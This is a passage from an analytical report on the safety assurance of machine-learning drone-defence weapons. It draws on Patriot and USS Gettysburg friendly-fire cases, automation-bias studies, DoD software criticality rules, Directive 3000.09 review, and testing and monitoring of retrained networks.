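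Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's later study of Patriot crews, describes a different sequence of events. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer at the command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit the jet.

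These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the campaign, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, but crew training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training for its "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly aircraft.

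The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriot missile system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq campaign, which involved nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

### How the control categories would rate the Patriot crews

Before the war, an analyst could reasonably have argued that the Tornado battery belonged in category 3, because the crew had to make the decision to fire and several protections backed them up.

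| Protection in the design | Condition on the night |
| --- | --- |
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado did not reply because of a fault |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had no codes loaded |
| Air picture from headquarters | The crew had only a radio relay through another battery |
| The crew's own judgement | Their training told them to trust the label |

The encrypted IFF was also a weak check because the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile. When the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were largely repeating a test that had contributed to the label, so their confirmation and the original error had the same cause. On a strict reading, the crew had no independent way to detect the mistake, which puts the function in category 1. A lenient analyst might choose category 2 because the crew had a minute to hold fire,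 but the index is SwCI 1 in both cases.

In the F/A-18 case, standby worked as an interlock because no missile could launch until a person changed the setting, but it did not check what the target was. If Hawley's account is right, the person who ordered the system out of standby did not realise that this would fire a missile, and his order returned the arrangement to category 1 or 2. A drone-defence programme could make the same mistake with a "ready" button that the crew believes only prepares the system but that also authorises the software to fire.

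Missing information was a problem again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 returning to its carrier and narrowly missed another. The crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a Navy investigation which found that the ship's IFF was not working and that the sailors on watch did not know. Some people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored or did not hear them. An operator therefore needs to know when a source of evidence has failed, and needs a way to make a refusal take effect. If the battery's camera freezes, for example, the launch controller should block the launch instead of letting the operator confirm it from an old picture.

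### Experiments on following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it with a task similar to the battery operator's. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The study compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

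Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. About half of the advice was wrong.

In the easier trials with wrong AI advice, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public did so 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested than when they described it as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to how often the public did.

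Most cadets resisted bad advice. They could check it against visible features of the aircraft, and they had committed to an answer before the advice arrived. Their military and AI training may also have helped, but the study cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in the earlier round, found that a little knowledge of AI can make people overconfident in it. A short course for operators might therefore do harm.

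The 8.3 per cent understates the share of wrong labels that the cadets would miss, because it leaves out cases in which a cadet's wrong first answer matched the wrong advice. A battery would still fire in those cases. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets misidentified 23 per cent of the aircraft. If their first answers were as accurate in the timed trials, they would have ended up with the wrong answer in roughly 31 per cent of the trials with wrong advice.

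The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials. That figure probably includes many cadets who were already right and kept their answer, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched to it. Other evidence does suggest that people often trust automation too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988 before the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down. An operator who can only refuse launches cannot make that mistake. If the battery also lets the operator fire at tracks the network has labelled harmless, the operator becomes a new cause of the mishap.

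Explanations and experience are unreliable remedies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy more than showing only the answer and a confidence score. A fluent summary from the battery's language model could have the same effect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that inexperienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but experienced pilots were more likely than novices to overlook problems that the automation had not flagged.

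### Whether confirmation is a real check

The argument for counting the operator as a safeguard is that people can use information the software lacks. The Tornado inquiry supports this, as it judged that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias.

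Kroll and Berzins, by contrast, argue that human supervisors of automated systems "are often ineffective" because people confuse modes, depend on the automation, tire of alarms and monitoring, and lose skills they seldom practise. They consider these problems manageable, but only if designers understand how the problems arise in the particular system. Hawley is more pessimistic. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. He reports that the Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events departed from the script.

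Much of this disagreement is about what the operator is doing. Identifying each target from the camera picture is a task that people can practise and testers can score. It is much harder to watch the network work correctly for 12 hours and notice one error, and adding a "confirm" button does not change that. The battery could show the operator the camera picture first and reveal the network's label only after the operator has answered. This takes longer, but it prevents the label from influencing the answer.

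Kroll and Berzins have the better default. Under the joint-service handbook, engineers should assume that software will fail unless analysis supports a lower probability of failure, and there is little reason to assume that an untested operator is more reliable. Smith nevertheless assumed in a fault-tree example that operators err once in 1,000 times, a far lower rate than any in the West Point results.

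### What the operator adds to the battery

Suppose that the network labels one civilian aircraft in 100 as a hostile drone, and that the operator stops a share *c* of these mistaken launches. Leaving out the battery's other checks, the rate is:

mistaken launches per civilian aircraft = 0.01 × (1 − c)

| Share of wrong labels the operator stops | Civilian aircraft fired on |
| --- | --- |
| 0%, because the operator approves everything | 1 in 100 |
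| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 69%, the rough figure for the cadets | About 1 in 320 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9%, Smith's assumption | 1 in 100,000 |

The time available for checking limits *c*. If a fifth of the wrong labels arrive too late for a proper check, even a perfect operator stops only 80 per cent of them, and the battery still fires on one civilian aircraft in 500.

The share also depends on how often the network is right. In a raid with 500 drones and ten civilian aircraft, a network that recognises 98 per cent of drones produces 490 correct "hostile drone" labels and, on average, 0.1 wrong ones. An operator who approves everything will be right about 4,900 times for each mistake, and this experience strongly encourages the operator to keep approving everything. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation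 is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers find errors harder to detect when the AI is very good at its task.

Improving the network can therefore make the operator a less effective safeguard. Suppose that retraining cuts the network's error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but the operator becomes less suspicious and stops 50 per cent of wrong labels instead of 90 per cent. The network's error rate has fallen tenfold, but the rate of mistaken launches has only halved, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

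### Measuring the operator's contribution

A programme can measure *c* before claiming it. Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, urged the US Navy to run regular experiments on teams of people and machines and to assess the results rigorously. For the battery, such a trial could proceed as follows, with the launcher disconnected:

1. Have ordinary crews identify recorded tracks from the camera and transponder alone. This shows whether they can do the task without the network.
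2. Give other crews of similar experience the same tracks with the network's labels, on the real screen and with the real time limits. If they miss more aircraft than the first group, the labels are misleading them.
3. Mix known wrong labels into long, otherwise normal shifts without announcing them. Include confident errors about air ambulances, silent transponders and several tracks at once.
4. Record how many wrong labels the operators stop, how many real drones they refuse to engage and how long they take.

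If the programme ignored refusals of correct labels, an operator who rejected every label would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* likewise says that tests of AI use in general have to measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

Suppose 20 crews see 10,000 labels, 200 of them wrong, and miss 30 of the wrong ones. The measured miss rate is 15 per cent. If the misses are independent, the programme can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 20 per cent, which supports a combined figure of one mistaken launch per 500 civilian aircraft. If two poor crews account for most of the misses, the result is less certain, and the programme has also found a training problem.

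In this trial one label in 50 is wrong, compared with one in 4,900 in the raid, so the crews may be unusually alert. Testing at the raid's rate is hardly practical. To show that they stop 99 per cent of wrong labels, operators would have to catch 299 without missing one, which would require about 1.5 million labels. A more practical approach is to repeat the trial with wrong labels at one in ten, one in 50 and one in 250. If crews miss a larger share of wrong labels as they become rarer, the programme should assume that performance in a raid will be worse than any of the three results.

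An operator's authority to override the system also needs testing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers must know they have this authority and must not suffer in their careers for using it. Testers could have a commander demand faster engagements halfway through a shift and see whether operators then reject fewer wrong labels. If they do, the hazard analysis should use the lower rejection rate, because a real raid will bring the same pressure.

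The military standard does not specify what value of *c* qualifies an operator as a protection under category 3. A programme should at least agree on a minimum with its safety reviewers before the trial, so that it cannot choose a convenient one afterwards. If the crews fall short of that minimum, the operator can stay and may still save lives, but the network should keep the criticality index it would have without an operator.

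## Accepting the remaining risk and keeping the approval valid

If the crews miss too many wrong labels in their trial, the drone-defence battery's network stays at SwCI 1. The engineers cannot do a meaningful code analysis of the network's weights, but the programme can still field the battery because the military standard lets a senior official accept the risk of unfinished work.

### Who can accept unfinished work

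Under the Department of Defense standard, if a required analysis or test task is missing or incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk at a level that depends only on the criticality index. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance.

The standard leaves the choice of accepting official to the Department's acquisition rules. The third column below gives the long-standing arrangement.

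| Index | Risk recorded if tasks are incomplete | Who can accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwCI 1 | High | Component acquisition executive, an armed service's top buying official | Yes |
| SwCI 2 | Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| SwCI 3 | Medium | Programme manager | No |
| SwCI 4 | Low | Programme manager | No |

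In November 2025 the Department announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, so a programme should confirm in writing who holds each power.

The recorded risk level does not depend on how much work is missing. A programme that has completed 102 of the 103 tasks gets the same "high" as one that has completed none, so the official needs to read the list of missing tasks. The engineers' opinion of the mishap's probability doesn't change the level either. They may believe that shooting down an air ambulance is improbable, which would normally make it a medium risk, but without the required work they have too little support for that belief.

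Lowering the index therefore removes tasks and also lets a less senior official accept the risk from any that remain undone. At SwCI 3 that official is the programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule. Reviewers have good reason to scrutinise any argument for moving a network down the scale.

An official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a programme may need several acceptances because a live firing, a public demonstration and fielding can each count as a separate event. For example, an official could accept the risk of test firings on a closed range but refuse the risk of using the same network near a city.

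### The weapon safety boards

A Navy or Marine Corps version of the battery would go before the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity runs. At several points in development, the programme presents its hazard analyses, test results and open risks to the board. A specialist panel examines the software in more detail. The board records findings that the programme must answer and recommends whether the weapon should proceed, but the officials in the table above accept the risk.

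The Army and Air Force have their own boards. For weapons that several services will use, the Department of Defense requires a joint review under procedures the services have agreed. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, whose guide contains the 103 tasks, handle the software part of the review. With a joint review, a programme may not have to answer the same questions three times, but each service still has to decide whether the weapon suits its own ships, aircraft or bases.

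### The senior review of autonomous weapons

A separate Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for research before development and the Under Secretary for acquisition before fielding.

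One of the directive's exemptions closely matches the battery. A weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it, it engages equipment instead of people, and it defends an occupied installation against urgent or massed attacks. The operator must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

| Battery design | Type under the directive | Senior review | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
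| The operator selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No | SwCI 1 or 2 |
| The battery fires after a delay unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised | No, if the operator has enough time | SwCI 1 |
| A separate controller completes the launch after two automatic checks | Autonomous | Yes | SwCI 2 |
| The battery fires immediately | Autonomous | Yes | SwCI 1 |

The second and third rows show that the two schemes can rank designs in opposite orders. Whether the directive requires senior review depends mainly on whether a person can intervene, while the criticality index depends on everything that could keep the label from leading to a mishap. A programme that avoids senior review by adding a stop button may therefore have more critical software than one that has to go through it.

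An exempt weapon still needs realistic testing, and the programme must document, before development and again before fielding, why the exemption applies. Commanders cannot use the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. A commander would need that approval to send the battery forward to hunt drones over enemy territory, because that is not local defence of an installation.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is in practice. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report quoted in Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through it. Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had triggered the review or any that did had received a waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the Department could not comment on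 the review of any particular weapon.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the January 2023 version of the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI for national security by early October, though some of those methods may be classified.

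A new definition could affect the battery's exemption. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Under this proposal, if the battery's network moved to a regional headquarters and sent targets to ten launchers, the network would count as an autonomous weapon system whenever no operator had to intervene.

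Congress may also put parts of the policy into law. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also require the Department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

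The repository would be valuable because one programme could learn from another's errors, such as mislabelling helicopters. But the same draft gives more work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose proposed budget the administration had cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. New testing duties will achieve little if the office has too few staff to examine the results.

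### The British approach

Britain relies more on the judgement of named people. Under the UK MoD policy on AI, risk owners must judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence supports users' confidence in it. If a programme can't comply with a requirement, it must assess and manage the extra risk. This resembles the American treatment of unfinished tasks, but the British policy has no table that assigns a fixed risk level to an unfinished task.

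The policy also calls for a record of why a programme chose AI over existing technology. For components with a major risk or above, people at the appropriate level of the AI governance chain must agree with that reasoning. The main British software safety standard, Def Stan 00-055, already addresses machine learning.

British safety law and practice also require the risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable*. If a £20,000 camera would prevent most mistaken launches, a British risk owner would need a good reason to leave it out, even if the risk without it seemed tolerable. The American standard also requires programmes to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, but the signature required depends on the risk level, so programmes face less pressure to keep improving a weapon once an official has accepted the risk. The weakness of the British approach is that two risk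 owners could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer first needs to know which parts of the weapon use machine learning. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of military AI testing, warns of "hidden AI" that users and testers don't know about, and recommends contracts that require developers to disclose it. For example, a commercial radar in the battery might use a small neural network to filter out birds before the data reaches the tracker.

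The following list combines points from the directive's fielding review with the particular problems of learned functions.

| Ask to see | Sign of a weak file |
| --- | --- |
| A list of every learned component, including purchased ones | The list covers only the components that the prime contractor built |
| The exact versions of the weights, code and training data behind each result | The tested and fielded versions differ, or nobody can say |
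| The reasons for the control category, and every program that uses the labels | "Operator in the loop" is the whole explanation |
| Each incomplete task, with its risk level and the signature accepting it | Every task is complete, but none produced evidence about the labels |
| Error rates for each aircraft type, with the number of independent flights | The file gives one average accuracy figure |
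| Tests of the safeguards on tracks that the network mislabels | Engineers multiplied two failure rates and assumed independence |
| The places, sensors, aircraft and enemy tactics that the approval covers | The approval covers "all operational environments" |
| Alarm levels for field monitoring, and the person who must act on them | The plan is to "monitor performance" |
| A test failure, and what the developers changed because of it | Nothing ever failed |

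The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. When a learned function passes every test at the first attempt, it is more likely that the tests were easy or that the developers left the failures out of the file than that the function is excellent. A reviewer can ask for the raw test log and pick ten tracks at random to rerun on the fielded version.

### Why an approval expires

An approval rests on evidence about a particular system in particular conditions. Retraining changes the weights, so every error rate measured before it describes the old network. A new radar changes the network's inputs but not its weights, and recordings from the old radar may no longer be a fair test. A new theatre brings different aircraft and terrain. Enemy adaptation is the easiest change to miss because it happens without any change to the battery or its location.

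The directive requires a new senior review when a modified version of an approved weapon differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. This rule covers modified versions, so a new enemy tactic does not clearly trigger it if the weapon stays the same.

The safety standard's rule is wider and also applies to weapons exempt from senior review. After fielding, the programme office must keep looking for changes in the hardware, software, users and missions, and an official must accept any new or increased risk. If enemy drones start to fly like light aircraft and the network begins to confuse the two, an official must accept the increased risk, because the earlier acceptance does not cover it.

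### A network that improves on average

Suppose the enemy starts to use drones that hover. The developers add recordings of these drones to the training data, retrain the network, and test the old and new versions on the same 10,000 civilian flights. The network makes an error when it labels a civilian aircraft as a hostile drone.

| Aircraft type | Test flights | Old network's errors | New network's errors |
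| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliners | 6,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Light aircraft | 3,500 | 70 | 21 |
| Ambulance helicopters | 500 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 10,000 | 80 | 40 |

The total number of errors has halved, but the error rate on ambulance helicopters has quadrupled, from one in 125 to one in 31. The network has probably learned to classify hovering objects as drones.

The new network's higher error rate on helicopters is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose both networks made errors on three of the helicopter flights, only the old network did on one, and only the new network did on 13. If the two were equally good on helicopters, a split at least this bad for the new network would happen about once in 1,100 tests. The engineers could easily have missed the problem with a smaller test, because the new network would have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on 50 helicopter flights.

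The hazard log can also hide the problem if it has a single entry for "firing on a civilian aircraft". The risk in that entry has fallen, so the programme may see no need to have the risk accepted again. A separate entry for ambulance helicopters would clearly show that the risk to them has risen.

Even then, the recorded level might stay the same. Suppose the battery's other checks stop 99 per cent of these errors. The chance of a mistaken launch rises from one in 12,500 to one in 3,125 per helicopter flight. Both figures count as "remote" on the standard's example scale, so the risk stays "serious" in the log. The standard still requires an official to accept the revised risk, and the official needs to see both figures to know what has changed.

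The programme could require both networks to agree before the battery treats an object as hostile. That would cut the helicopter errors to three in 500, but the old network would miss many of the hovering drones that prompted the retraining. Adding more helicopter flights to the training data is probably better, though it takes longer. Meanwhile, the programme could disable automatic fire against anything that hovers and leave those tracks to an operator.

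Before retraining begins, the programme could set a maximum error rate for each aircraft type and rule that a new network exceeding any of these limits will not replace the old one, however good its average is. This would prevent most arguments about such cases.

### Testing each update

*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests after a change to find anything that has become worse. The directive requires this after every later change to show that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools wherever feasible. Most of this testing takes little effort for a neural network, because a computer can run all the stored recordings through the new weights overnight and list every track whose label has changed.

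Reusing the same recordings gradually makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a network exactly at the permitted error limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developers train ten such networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40 per cent

If all ten networks were tested on the same flights, their results would not be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower. Choosing the best of ten would still make that network look better than it is. The programme should reserve some new flights for testing the version it intends to field and record how many versions it tried.

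The directive also calls for proof that developers can reprogram an AI system quickly on new data and correct unintended behaviour in time. That makes sense against an enemy who adapts every few weeks. The programme should measure the time from a reported error to an approved correction, not just the time to retrain. If retraining takes two days but new test flights take two months, the retrained network will not be fully tested until those flights are finished.

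### Monitoring after fielding

The battery records every track, and a day later the crew can check many of the network's labels against air traffic records to find civilian aircraft wrongly labelled hostile. Most of these errors cause no harm because a safeguard or an operator stops the launch. If the safeguards stop 99 per cent of wrong labels, about 100 near misses occur for every mistaken launch, so counting near misses gives a much earlier warning than waiting for an accident.

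Suppose 100 ambulance helicopters pass a battery each month, and the accepted error rate is one in 125. The programme could suspend automatic fire if the network mislabels four or more in a month. At the accepted rate, this rule would cause a needless suspension in fewer than 1 per cent of months. If the error rate quadrupled, as in the retraining example, the network would reach the threshold in about 40 per cent of months, so detection would take two and a half months on average. Combining the results from 20 batteries would reveal the increase much sooner, provided they all ran the same version in similar conditions.

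This kind of monitoring works poorly for enemy drones because they have no filed flight plans. The programme can instead watch for indirect signs, such as more tracks without rotor flicker or a sudden rise in low scores, and then send a team to examine the recordings.

Updates need to be authorized as well as tested. The battery should run only weights that carry a valid digital signature from the approving office, and it should keep the previous version so that a crew can return to it. The White House memorandum supports this by requiring that no company be able to materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For the battery's language model, this rules out a common commercial arrangement in which the supplier replaces the model on its own servers and the customer finds out afterwards.

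### Whether safety review slows fielding too much

Pentagon leaders think delay is itself a risk, and drone defence is one of their main examples. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memorandum that lists lengthy safety reviews among the obstacles and instructs reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. The corrected copy, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

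The argument for this has some merit, because a hazard analysis of the battery counts the people it might kill by mistake but may leave out those who die because it arrived six months late. A successful enemy attack isn't a mishap. An official who sees only the estimate of mistaken deaths will tend to wait. CSIS adds that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement.

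The objection is that the new rule exposes only one kind of mistake. A reviewer has to report a delay after asking for 500 more helicopter flights, but reports nothing after approving the network too early unless something goes wrong. Haste can also reduce protection. After the first Patriot shootdown, a standby order left the launchers less ready to fire at real missiles.

It is also unclear how much delay safety review causes. The September memorandum lists radio-frequency approvals as another cause, and Vincent's account gives no separate figures for the two. A programme that cut its safety tests might still wait months for permission to use its radar.

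Some reforms could save time without reducing the evidence. Under the September memorandum, the task force will store common hazard assessments and approved protections for counter-drone weapons. A second programme using the same missile could reuse work on its fuze and launcher, but evidence about a network's labels would transfer only if the radar, terrain and aircraft were similar. CNAS recommends shared, validated simulation tools, and test safety rules that account for the lower danger to people when a system has no crew.

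A more worrying change could come from the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to discuss new acquisition powers for it with Congress. If the command both bought the battery and represented its users, the official who accepts a high risk and the user representative who must agree could work for the same commander. The safety standard requires the two to be of equivalent rank, but that gives little protection if they also answer to the same commander and face the same deadline.

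For the battery, fielding in stages would probably satisfy both sides better than a waiver or a long wait. At first, the crew could select every target themselves from the camera and transponder, while the network labelled tracks without showing the crew its labels. The airfield would have a working defence at once, and each month of ordinary traffic would add labelled flights from the place where the battery will operate. The programme could then seek separate acceptance of automatic fire, using those flights as evidence.
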